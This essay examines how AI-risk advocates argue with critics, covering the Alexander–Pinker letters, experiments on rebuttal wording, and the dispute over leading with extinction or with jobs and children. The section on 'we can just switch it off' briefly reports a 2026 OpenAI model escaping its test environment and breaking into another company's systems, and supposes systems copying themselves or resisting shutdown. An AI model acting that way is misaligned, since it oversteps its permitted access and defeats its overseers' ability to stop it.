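Alexander's best evidence comes from predictions that Pinker had already made. In June 2022 the two took part in an argument, partly by email, about whether language models would keep improving as companies made them larger. Aaronson wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker, Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were, on the whole, more impressed by its blunders.

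In one blunder, the early models could not say how many trophies were on a table after somebody put down two and added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI still couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. Alexander adds that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, though this is OpenAI's own claim.

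So Alexander was right about the trend, and Pinker conceded most of this in what he said about language models. The 2022 argument worked much as Pinker says a bet should, because both sides committed to claims that could be checked against later events. But the argument was about ability, and Pinker could accept every forecast Alexander made and still say that a more capable machine need not want to harm anyone.

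Several readers noticed this at the time. In comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, an admirer of Pinker's books was sad that he had argued for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another quoted his phrase "an alpha-male lust for domination" and thought he had misunderstood the other side. The gap was still being discussed in 2026, when Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* included segments called "Pinker vs. Instrumental Convergence" and "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?".

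By the four-level rule for arguments, what Pinker owed was a response to criticism, and he could give that in writing.

Pinker's letters have also moved at least one reader towards his side. The political commentator Richard Hanania, who published an email discussion with him, says in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* that talking to Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson shifted his views on AI risk quite a bit. Hanania had suggested to Pinker that arguments over *g* lead people to imagine a single scale of intelligence for all species and machines. If he is right, Alexander's appeal to *g* may persuade readers who know the research on it for a reason that has little to do with AI. Hanania already knew both men, so he is not a typical reader.

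### The charge of dishonour

Alexander kept his complaint about Pinker's conduct separate from his answers to Pinker's arguments, so readers can judge each on its own. On the day of the challenge, he had accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people who fear AI do so because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid and deserve to be laughed at.

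Pinker was puzzled by this. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's integrity, and wrote that he had never criticised or publicly disagreed with him, let alone called him names. He still thought most doom scenarios preposterous but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

Alexander and Pinker were partly talking about different things. Alexander complained about what Pinker had said of a group, "us", and included other people's posts that Pinker had shared. Pinker denied that his own words had insulted Alexander individually, so both could be right. Pinker's claim that they had never publicly disagreed is harder to reconcile with 2022, when they were on opposite sides of an argument that became public.

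An older text, Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), reproduces comments in which Pinker said that discussions of existential threat had lost touch with evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI, and that participants pile one dubious assumption on another. This is harsh, but it is about how people reason. He also wrote that they share a bad habit "(not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruism communities, two overlapping movements that try to apply careful reasoning to belief and to charity. The words in brackets are about who the people are and don't show that they are wrong, but they are much milder than remarks about sex or lifestyle. Evidence that Pinker did what Alexander describes would have to come from the posts he wrote or shared.

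Other critics do make the argument from lifestyle, which the journalist Jesse Singal calls "The Weirdo Argument". In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal agrees that many people in AI safety come from odd subcultures, discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of these people, and says their oddness shouldn't affect how anyone weighs their claims. His example is a *New York Times* column in which the computer scientist Cal Newport contrasted the rationalists with calmer voices such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal points out that Huang has more reason than anyone to discourage alarm. That is also a comment on motive, but a fair one, because Newport had offered Huang's calm as evidence.

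A personal accusation also changes what the other person writes next. Pinker spent several paragraphs of his first letter on apology and denial before he reached his arguments. His second letter opens with the heading "Really? Really?", which turns Alexander's own phrase against him.

An earlier quarrel, over Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, went worse. In 2019 Torres, who studies existential risk, ended a Salon article by urging readers to look for "hidden — or perhaps intentionally concealed — errors" in the book. Pinker's reply, published on Why Evolution Is True as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), opens with Torres's apparent grudge against the New Atheists and Salon's willingness to publish it. Readers who only wanted to know whether Pinker had quoted somebody correctly had to read two theories about motives first.

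An advocate who thinks a critic has been unfair can quote the sentence, show what is wrong with it and let readers judge the critic's character. Till and colleagues' participants trusted factual comments more than attacks, which is another reason to do this. The accusation didn't end this exchange, though, as Pinker replied with a much longer letter.

### What they wrote next

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 15 October 2026) answers the objection that AI companies warn of extinction to promote their products, distract people from present harms or get rules that shut out smaller rivals. Alexander calls all three stories clearly false. He argues that independent experts are just as worried, that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid. On the first point, he cites a survey of 1,580 AI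 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

The survey shows that many people without a product to sell share the concern. The headline figure doesn't compare them with researchers inside the companies, so it doesn't establish his claim that they are "just as concerned". The argument about earlier warnings is stronger, because a belief someone held before founding a company can't have started as marketing for it. A company can still exploit a sincere belief, so Kaplan's point that Anthropic benefits from the publicity still holds.

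Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which Quillette listed as a 52-minute read, compared with 8 minutes for his first letter. The reply opens with a quotation from *AI 2027*, the forecast Alexander co-wrote in 2025, in which an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and hunts the survivors with drones. After the Munk Debate, one reader had worried that critics would pick apart any specific scenario, and Pinker's opening is a good example of that danger. He does mention that 2027 was only the forecasters' single most likely year when they published, and that their medians, the dates by which they put the odds at 50%, were later.

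He also attacks Alexander's probabilities, which he gives as between one in five and one in three, citing two posts. Robbins, a writer who joined the exchange four days later, quotes 25 to 30%, and IT之家 reports 20% from a June post. A range like that is normal for a guess about an unprecedented event, but anyone who publishes several figures should expect critics to compare them. Pinker called such estimates "moods with decimal points".

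*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a satire in which the novelist awards points to Alexander and Pinker. Pinker wins a point for describing intelligence as a mechanism and loses half a point for taking fifty pages to do it. Putting the argument in writing rather than on a stage didn't stop onlookers from scoring it. Robbins also makes the useful observation that both men think AI is dangerous and want regulation but not a ban, and that they disagree mainly about what kind of thing the machine is. This may understate their difference on policy. IT之家 reports that Alexander wants international agreements to slow AI development, which goes beyond the safety engineering that Pinker recommends.

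On the day Robbins published, Pinker appeared on the podcast of Michael Shermer, who runs *Skeptic* magazine. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces him by saying that Pinker thinks the arguments of people who fear AI deserve much more scrutiny. The title suggests that Shermer already mostly agreed. Pinker had good reasons to avoid an audience vote, but an interview with a sympathetic host doesn't replace the pushback Alexander had asked for.

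### Answers that stay online

In the 2022 comments on Pinker, someone suggested that he might never have read about instrumental convergence and asked for good introductions. A standing FAQ page meets this need. Yudkowsky and Soares have one to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bengio published one on catastrophic AI risks about a year before his catalogue.

An online page of answers suits doubts that are common but that no famous critic defends, such as why nobody can just unplug the machine. Alexander told Pinker that he felt they had already had this discussion. An advocate in that position can link to a careful answer instead of writing a worse one. Online answers can also be updated to address objections that reviewers raise after a book is printed.

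The weakness is that the advocate both chooses and writes the questions. An advocate may be tempted to include a version of an objection that is easy to answer, and readers who hold a better version will notice. For example, "Won't a smart AI be nice?" is much easier to answer than Mitchell's question about common sense. The advocate could quote the critic's published wording, or send the critic a draft of the question and ask whether it is fair. Pinker's point about experiments and LeCun's about turbojets belong on such a page too, even if the advocate has to concede part of them to answer honestly.

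Readers also have to seek these pages out. Someone who thinks AI risk is science fiction won't open a long list of answers about it, so the pages probably help people who are already curious and advocates who need material for other replies.

### The five questions for writing

Writers can choose their topic and take their time, but they can't control which points the other side will answer. Alexander's promise to address Pinker's arguments in order is a simple remedy, because readers can then see if he skips one. Length is a problem for both sides, since few readers will finish a 52-minute letter and many will encounter it through a summary or a joke.

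Errors are easier to check in writing than in any spoken format. Alexander could show readers Pinker's predictions from 2019 to 2023, and anyone could look them up. This works best if the writer links to the whole original, since a screenshot removes the context.

The weak point of open letters is their audience. Pinker wrote in Quillette and Alexander on his own blog, so each mostly reached people who had chosen to read him. An advocate could ask the critic's magazine to print the reply, as Persuasion did with Kaplan's answer to Miotti. A catalogue or a question page depends on links and searches for its readers.

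Writing takes longer than talking, and a public exchange can take weeks. Alexander's challenge also brought Pinker many would-be promoters whom neither man had invited. A private email inviting Pinker to exchange letters might have led to much the same arguments with less bad feeling, though fewer people would have heard about them.

Pinker's doubts about GPT-3 were reasonable, but he extended them to its successors, and this now counts against him because his remarks remain on record. An advocate who writes that AI "cannot yet" do something should name the system as well as the date.

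## Wording a rebuttal

Alexander and Pinker had days or weeks to choose their words, but a few phrases still caused much of the trouble between them. Researchers have tested some wording choices by comparing how people react to different versions of the same reply. Most of these experiments concern vaccines or evolution, where scientists agree and the opponent is mistaken, so they are better evidence of how readers react to wording than of who is right about AI. There are also few of them, and Till and colleagues wrote in 2025 that evidence was limited on how to word comments that counter false claims about science.

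### Facts about the subject or flaws in the argument

A topic rebuttal gives the facts about the disputed issue, and a technique rebuttal exposes a flaw in the way the opponent argues. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) compared the two in six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Five experiments were about vaccination against an invented disease, dysomeria, and one was about climate change.

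In each experiment, participants read or heard a denier being interviewed. The researchers then randomly assigned them to receive no reply, a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal or both. Before and after the discussion, participants rated the recommended action, such as getting vaccinated, and said how likely they were to take it.

In one version the denier, Mr Miller, says nobody should have to accept a vaccine that isn't 100% safe. The topic rebuttal is that official laboratories check every batch. The technique rebuttal is that Miller has an "impossible expectation", since nobody can guarantee complete safety for aspirin or heart surgery either.

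The table gives the combined results in standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare results measured on different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before (all groups) | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Any rebuttal, compared with none | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| Groups that got a topic rebuttal, compared with those that didn't | +0.21 | +0.33 |
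| Groups that got a technique rebuttal, compared with those that didn't | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Both kinds, compared with only one | +0.14 (not significant) | +0.09 (not significant) |

The figures for each kind of rebuttal are lower than the figures for rebuttal of any kind, partly because half of each comparison group had received the other kind. Both kinds worked, but combining them brought no clear gain, although the WHO's European office had expected the combination to work best. The results don't rule out a small benefit, but in the largest experiment, with 921 people, the combination did no better than a single rebuttal. By 2022 Betsch and colleagues were summarising the WHO's advice as using one or the other. This is a reason for an advocate with thirty seconds or one paragraph to make one point properly.

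Schmid and Betsch also looked for backfire, where a correction strengthens the belief it is meant to weaken, and found no sign of it. In the American samples, conservatives who read a rebuttal scored about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale than conservatives who read none, while for liberals the difference was 5 to 7 points. The researchers call these comparisons only suggestive because they hadn't designed the experiments to make them.

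A change to the closing sentence of one reply may have altered the result of Schmid and Betsch's third experiment. In the second, the reply that contained only a technique rebuttal had ended by comparing the risks of the disease and the vaccine. The researchers decided that this comparison was a fact about the topic, so they replaced it with a statement that the denier's claims "are not tenable". The technique rebuttal then had no detectable effect, and people rated the advocate's character more negatively than in the other rebuttal groups. Schmid and Betsch suspect that the new sentence sounded too dismissive, but the old version may also have worked partly because of the fact they removed. They didn't test the two endings side by side, but in later experiments they ended every reply with a recommendation to get vaccinated. A writer can similarly end with information that readers can use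 instead of a verdict on the opponent.

It isn't clear why the rebuttals work or how long their effect lasts. Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that technique rebuttals made the denier seem less persuasive or taught people to recognise persuasion tactics. They contacted one group again after a week but did not analyse the answers, because people who had heard no reply and had moved furthest towards the denier were more likely to drop out.

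Technique rebuttals are attractive because deniers use the same few techniques on many subjects. Schmid and Betsch list fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, selective evidence, and misrepresentation or false logic. Some of these appear in arguments about AI. Evidence is selective, for example, when a critic lists only a chatbot's silliest mistakes or an advocate lists only its most alarming test results.

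But many of the important criticisms of AI risk, such as LeCun's comparison with turbojets and Kaplan's point about defining superintelligence, are arguments that need an answer rather than tricks. An advocate who calls them "denialist techniques" will look evasive. Critics can use the labels too, for example by calling Bengio's demand for very strong evidence of safety an impossible expectation. A good test of a label is whether somebody who shares the critic's conclusion would still recognise the flaw it names. If not, it is better to answer the point with facts.

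### Hostility, and the word "obvious"

In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, Schmid and Werner (2023) tested whether an angry reply persuades fewer people. They ran four experiments with 3,226 American adults, three about the dysomeria vaccine and one about genetically modified food. Participants read an exchange on an invented social media platform in which a denier and an advocate each posted twice. The hostile versions used the same arguments with added swear words, insults and capital letters.

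Compared with no reply, a polite rebuttal improved attitudes by 0.53 standard deviations and intentions by 0.42, while a hostile one improved them by 0.39 and 0.34. When Schmid and Werner compared the two tones directly, the polite rebuttal did better by 0.13 for attitudes and 0.08 for intentions, though the difference for intentions was not statistically significant. They had decided beforehand that effects below 0.2 were too small to matter. The difference for intentions is reliably below 0.2, but the difference for attitudes could be as high as 0.21, so we can be less sure that it is trivial.

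Hostility did much more damage to how competent the replies seemed. Readers rated the advocate's hostile posts 0.80 standard deviations lower than the polite ones, and the denier's 0.95 lower. An advocate who loses his temper once may still persuade people on that issue, but they will think less of him, which could matter if he needs them to listen again. The experiments covered a single exchange between strangers, so they can't show the effects of being rude for years.

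The denier's insults also did little to reduce his influence. People who read the hostile version were only 0.12 standard deviations more willing to get vaccinated or buy the food than those who read the polite one. A rude critic may therefore still need an answer.

Advocates are more likely to be mildly condescending to critics in print than to swear at them. Yudkowsky once posted a list of ten "obvious" reasons why AI is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, beginning with the fact that nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity and don't replicate or improve themselves. One reader who shared his concern thought the list was otherwise brilliant, but that using the word "obvious" amounted to calling everyone who disagreed a moron. Another reader replied that the list wasn't personal, and that anyone who took offence had already made up their mind.

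The second reader may be right about people with firm views. But onlookers who haven't thought much about AI also see the list, and the word implies that they should have worked this out already. Deleting it wouldn't weaken the argument. "Simply", "of course" and "anyone who understands the technology" often have the same effect. Schmid and Werner didn't test such phrases, so there is no measurement of how much harm the phrases do.

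Exaggerated certainty can come across in a similar way. An advocate who says doom is 99% certain may mean it is 99% certain if companies keep using current methods and no government intervenes. Listeners who hear only the number may decide that nobody could know that and stop listening. Stating the condition first gives doubters something specific to question.

### Explanations and analogies

Advocates use many analogies, such as builders destroying an ants' nest or an aeroplane without landing gear. Little and Sulik (2025), in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, compared analogies with literal explanations as answers to the popular argument that humans can't have descended from monkeys because there are still monkeys.

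Little and Sulik first collected 100 Twitter replies to the question. Of these, 42% insulted the person who posted it, 32% explained something about evolution and 28% used an analogy, and some did more than one. They then showed 505 Americans a selection based on these replies. About half of the participants accepted evolution, and the rest rejected it or weren't sure. Each participant rated the original question, one literal explanation and two analogies on sliders from 0 to 100 for how well they understood each one, how effective they found its reasoning and how much it persuaded them.

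Some people ask why there are still monkeys if we evolved from them. One literal reply was that this assumes we descend from monkeys, when they are more like our cousins. Another reply used an analogy, asking why you still have cousins if you are descended from your grandparents, and ended with "Same logic."

People rated the literal explanations about 20 points higher on average than the analogies, and this held on all three scales, whether or not they accepted evolution. The doubters found the literal replies about as persuasive as the original question, although they said they understood them less well. Analogies that copied the form of the question scored about 4 points lower than those that didn't. Some analogies were comparisons with religion, such as asking why there are still Catholics if Protestants split off from them. Twitter users had presumably chosen these with religious doubters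 in mind, but they scored about 5 points below the other analogies.

The study doesn't show that writers should avoid analogies altogether. The literal replies named the false assumption and corrected it, while the analogies were one-line retorts that left readers to find the mistake themselves. An analogy that follows an explanation might do better, but Little and Sulik didn't test that. They also studied only one argument, and asked people how persuaded they felt instead of measuring whether beliefs changed.

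Still, the result matches the complaints about Yudkowsky's analogies in his interview with Klein, and the flags raised when Shapira answered Ishan with an analogy to the origin of life. Ishan had asked how something happens, and an analogy only shows that something similar has happened elsewhere.

Readers can also focus on the wrong feature of an analogy. A critic may answer Soares's comparison with ants by saying that people can negotiate or make contracts with AI but not with ants. That is a fair point, but the comparison is about indifference. The advocate can prevent some of these misreadings by saying what the comparison is meant to show.

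### Admitting that the critic has a point

A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions arguments against it and may or may not refute them. In a 1999 meta-analysis of about a hundred comparisons, the persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that, on average, messages that raised an objection and refuted it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, and messages that left the objection unanswered were slightly less persuasive. Mike Allen found the same ranking in a 1991 meta-analysis.

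Advertising was a partial exception, where an admission without a refutation made the advertiser more credible but didn't make the advertisement more persuasive. People may expect advertisers to hide faults and be pleasantly surprised by honesty. Many onlookers also suspect advocates of exaggerating, so an admission might improve how they see the advocate too, though this is a guess.

The effect of a two-sided message may also last better if the audience later hears the other side. Lumsdaine and Janis (1953) gave students a talk arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. Some students heard only the supporting arguments, and others heard objections as well. Later, some students in each group heard a talk arguing the opposite. Of these, the students who had already heard objections were much more likely to keep their view. This matters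 for AI risk because anyone who follows the subject will eventually read critics such as Pinker or LeCun.

Some objections, such as Pinker's point that even a superintelligence would have to learn by observation and experiment, are harder to handle because the advocate can't fully refute them. Going by the meta-analyses, an advocate who admits such a point and moves on will be somewhat less persuasive. Leaving it out would be misleading, and a critic will probably raise it anyway. The advocate can often accept the fact and dispute what follows from it. If the advocate can't do even that, honesty requires admitting the point, though this makes the case less persuasive.

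### Describing AI in human terms

Writers on AI often say that a system "wants", "thinks" or "lies". Mitchell thinks people imagine intentions in AI, and other critics worry that such language exaggerates what AI can do and makes people more afraid of it than they should be. If so, advocates who use these words would be gaining support through their wording.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 American adults between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of explanatory articles. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The researchers wrote two versions for each subject, one that used human terms and one that didn't. For example, the version in human terms said that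 nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The researchers measured thirteen outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it and whether it will replace workers. They used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the wording matters and that it doesn't. When they combined the two subjects, the data favoured no difference on twelve outcomes and were inconclusive on one. For language models alone, the data favoured no difference on seven outcomes, weakly favoured an effect on one (whether AI will match human teachers) and were inconclusive on the other five, including loss of control. So the study is stronger evidence about AI in general than about language models, which advocates mostly discuss.

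A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. This suggests that a single reading session can change opinions, and that the content of a text matters more than its verbs. The drop in confidence about testing is less certain, because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, always in the same order. The second set may have drawn more doubtful answers whatever people had read.

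The study tested explanatory articles, so human terms might matter more in a text about an AI that resists its makers, or after years of exposure. But if they add little, advocates can drop them wherever a critic would object. "The AI wants to survive" invites an argument about whether machines have desires. "A system can't finish its task if somebody switches it off" makes the point about instrumental convergence without that argument. Removing every ordinary verb would be a mistake, though, because most readers understand "the program found a flaw in the website", and a longer technical phrase would be harder to read without being more accurate.

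### Three answers to "we can just switch it off"

One of the claims on Shapira's list is that people can just disconnect an AI's power. The objection is reasonable, because companies do switch AI systems off whenever they like. The three replies below are illustrations, and nobody has tested them. The first is a topic rebuttal:

> Switching a system off works if people notice the problem in time and control every computer it runs on. In 2026 an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and broke into another company's systems. A more capable one might copy itself to computers that its makers don't control.

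Schmid and Betsch's results suggest that this would do more good than silence. The effect would probably be smaller than in their experiments, where the advocate could say the scientific evidence was clear. Here the first two sentences are hard to dispute, but the third is a prediction. A critic could also point out that Kaplan's account of the incident gives no sign that the model resisted being switched off, so the advocate should present the break-in as evidence that a system can get out, not as evidence that people couldn't stop it.

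Beliefs about whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI may also be hard to change. Hou and colleagues asked about this as part of their questions on losing control, and the results on loss of control were inconclusive even among people who had read the warnings about catastrophe. With only 97 readers, the study could have missed a modest change.

The second reply is a technique rebuttal:

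> This objection assumes that people will always be able to outwit the system, but the warning is about a system that can outwit them. If it predicted that somebody was about to switch it off, it could try to stop them, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

The experiments give no reason to expect this reply to work better or worse than the facts, or to expect much from using both. It will stay accurate for longer than the first reply, since it doesn't depend on a news story. But calling the objection a fallacy would be a mistake, because a critic could say that the reply rests on the assumption that somebody will build such a capable system, which is what the two sides disagree about. The reply is best when it shows a doubter which question to argue about next. Ending it with "so this argument is not tenable" would make it worse, and beginning it with "obviously" would make it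 worse still.

The third reply is an analogy:

> A company can fire a dishonest accountant at any time, but first it has to catch him.

This reply is short and easy to remember, and it contains the useful idea that an off switch depends on somebody noticing. But Little and Sulik's ratings suggest that people would find it less clear and less persuasive than either of the other replies, whether or not they worry about AI. A version that copied the form of the objection, such as "If companies can just fire dishonest accountants, why is there still embezzlement?", might do slightly worse. LeCun could also easily answer that accountants steal because they want money, a motive he doesn't expect machines to have. An advocate who likes the comparison can put it after a literal explanation and add that it is about detection, not greed.

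Any of the three rebuttals could begin by agreeing that people can switch off today's chatbots, which would make it a two-sided message with a refutation. On social media, where there may be room for only one sentence, the first sentence of the topic rebuttal is probably the best choice. It is literal and polite, it doesn't describe the system in human terms, and a doubter can see which two conditions to question.

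## Extinction or nearer harms: what to put first

When advocates aren't replying to a critic, they pick the subject themselves. In a petition, an opening statement or a chat with a neighbour, they have to decide whether to start with extinction or with nearer harms, which people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or harm to children. MIRI wants advocates to state the extinction claim plainly. The Seismic Foundation, which researches public opinion on AI, wants them to begin with jobs and children because, as The Argument's poll found, many people who think extinction likely still don't rank AI among their top issues.

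### The case for plain speech

In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) aims to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, because it thinks nothing less will prevent extinction. It expects ordinary legislation to end in an ineffective compromise. It argues that politicians will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that the technology would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, it asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, chip controls and procedures they would need to halt development if they decided to.

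MIRI has three reasons for being blunt about this. Many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give a milder version in public, so hardly anyone is making the full case. Audiences are also tired of political manoeuvring and notice when somebody manipulates them. And only the full message can justify asking for a worldwide halt. This last reason is the strongest, because a listener who has heard only about lost jobs has a reason to support retraining or unemployment pay, but not a halt. MIRI accepts that some people will dismiss it or stop inviting it for a while.

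In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues to other advocates that listeners pick up the speaker's attitude, so an advocate who seems ashamed of the extinction claim teaches them that it is shameful. He describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim they made was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe people out and that the process might start in as little as three years.

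He also thinks people sense something "fishy" when somebody warns of extinction but makes only a mild request. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and ask for stronger rules. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter, a friend of Soares, concluded that a slightly weaker version might have survived. Soares concluded that the message had failed, because politicians were still discussing AI rules as a gift to China or to big technology companies. But he admits that he and his friend each saw the veto as support for what they already believed, so it can't settle their disagreement.

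His other evidence is the early response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and few of the celebrities they cold-emailed replied. The friend who worked on SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements, but still wasn't sure that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

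Some respected people will put their names to a blunt claim, which is more than many advocates expected. But nobody sent similar people a milder book for comparison, and the members of Congress who praised this one in private would not do so in public. Soares says that by courage he means what people say, not how they say it, and that arrogance can cause a backlash, so an advocate can follow his advice and remain polite.

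### MIRI's view of credibility

MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode*, by a member of its communications team, argues that "respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not". Advocates often confuse the two. An advocate can lose respectability by saying something that sounds strange, but losing credibility is worse because people then stop assuming that the advocate means what they say.

The team's writers therefore follow strict rules. They avoid euphemisms, express uncertainty and don't knowingly use weak arguments. They don't ask for more or less than they want as a bargaining tactic. They don't hide their intentions, or rely on plans that work only if a chain of other people's reactions happens in the right order. The last rule excludes the gradual approach almost by definition, because that approach needs worry about children to lead to laws that later protect against extinction.

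The rules have drawbacks. The author says that the team had published disappointingly little in the previous six months, and that readers used to advertising may look for hidden motives in anything engaging.

MIRI's leaders are also open about being nearly certain of doom, which one sympathetic reader considered MIRI's least credible point. The reader wanted MIRI to say instead that experts disagree widely, and that nobody should build such a system until they know it is safe. Someone who works at MIRI, giving a personal view, answered that it would be dishonest for people who are sure to say "we're really not sure". An advocate can avoid this conflict by giving both their own estimate and the experts', as in "I think it's 90%, and many experts say 5%". This is less dramatic, but a critic who looks up the expert surveys won't find anything the advocate left out.

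### The case for jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that officials and lobbyists decide issues that the public ranks low, and that AI companies can afford a lot of lobbying. They conclude that advocates need voters who care enough to act, and they doubt that warnings of extinction will produce such voters.

They give psychological reasons for this. People tend to avoid reminders of their own death and to hold on to their existing views when reminded. They also underestimate exponential growth, so stories of AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, whereas everyone can imagine losing a job or a child.

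These effects come from research on other subjects, and the researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of them in messages about AI. Fear of death also does not fit easily with one of their own examples. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed opinion by showing mass death. They reply that in 1983 millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, but it suggests that the obstacle is unfamiliarity rather than fear of death, and an advocate might reduce unfamiliarity with a good example.

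Their other evidence comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when CAIS published its statement in May 2023, but from a very low base, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Both rose in August 2025, when the press covered a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot. Searches reflect curiosity, which may not last, and the researchers call this evidence limited.

They want advocates to go beyond nearer harms. They argue that a scandal about chatbots and children could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and that the same institutions could later deal with catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about issues such as air quality and wildlife. They also warn that campaigns might win only age limits on chatbots, or provoke the industry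 into dismissing all AI risk as a moral panic.

Whether this plan is good enough depends on what an advocate thinks would prevent a catastrophe. Someone who thinks audits and testing would greatly lower the risk could reasonably accept a slow route to them, but someone who shares MIRI's view that only a worldwide halt will do gains much less, even if all those laws pass. Better data on which messages persuade people would not resolve that disagreement.

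### A broad coalition and its price

Part of the case for a coalition is that the AI safety movement is small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with larger groups. He says Congress will pass something about AI whether or not advocates take part, and that those who organise will shape it. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on extinction risk, says openly that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

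The commentator Anton Leicht argues that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints about AI will end up dropping extinction, because it is easier to rally people around stopping data centres or protecting children. He thinks advocates' best assets are the credibility of their experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both. Transformer replies that extinction already comes last among the public's concerns, so it may need allies to get onto the agenda at all. This does not address Leicht's point that allies may bargain the issue away later.

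Transformer also suggests that warning of extinction without giving people a political outlet may be dangerous. In April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk. One case can't show that the message caused the attack, and the same article notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

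### The Seismic message test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one chose the most and the least compelling of four messages picked at random. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in 2024.

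This technique, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), stops people from rating everything highly. Each person saw each message about three times, so the researchers could rank the messages from nearly 16,000 questions.

| Theme | Result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, with the least variation in scores | Women, people aged 65 and over |
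| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often chosen as least compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often chosen as least compelling | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups. The abstract says it did worst "across all demographics", but the result for the youngest adults contradicts this.

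The test is good evidence about which short message people say they prefer, but it doesn't measure whether any message changed a belief. Suppose 30 people in 100 would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 28 would sign after reading about extinction. If most readers slightly preferred the jobs message, the extinction message would lose most comparisons, just as it would if it led nobody to sign. The scores show how the messages rank and how far apart they are relative to each other, but not how much effect any of them has.

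People may also choose a message because they already agree with it. Someone worried about being laid off will find a sentence about layoffs compelling without learning anything from it. An unfamiliar claim could change more minds and still rank lower. In Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard, people who had heard only a little about extinction risk changed their views most after an hour of explanation, although that audience was unusually sympathetic. The Seismic messages were too short to explain anything, and the extinction claim needs more explanation than the others.

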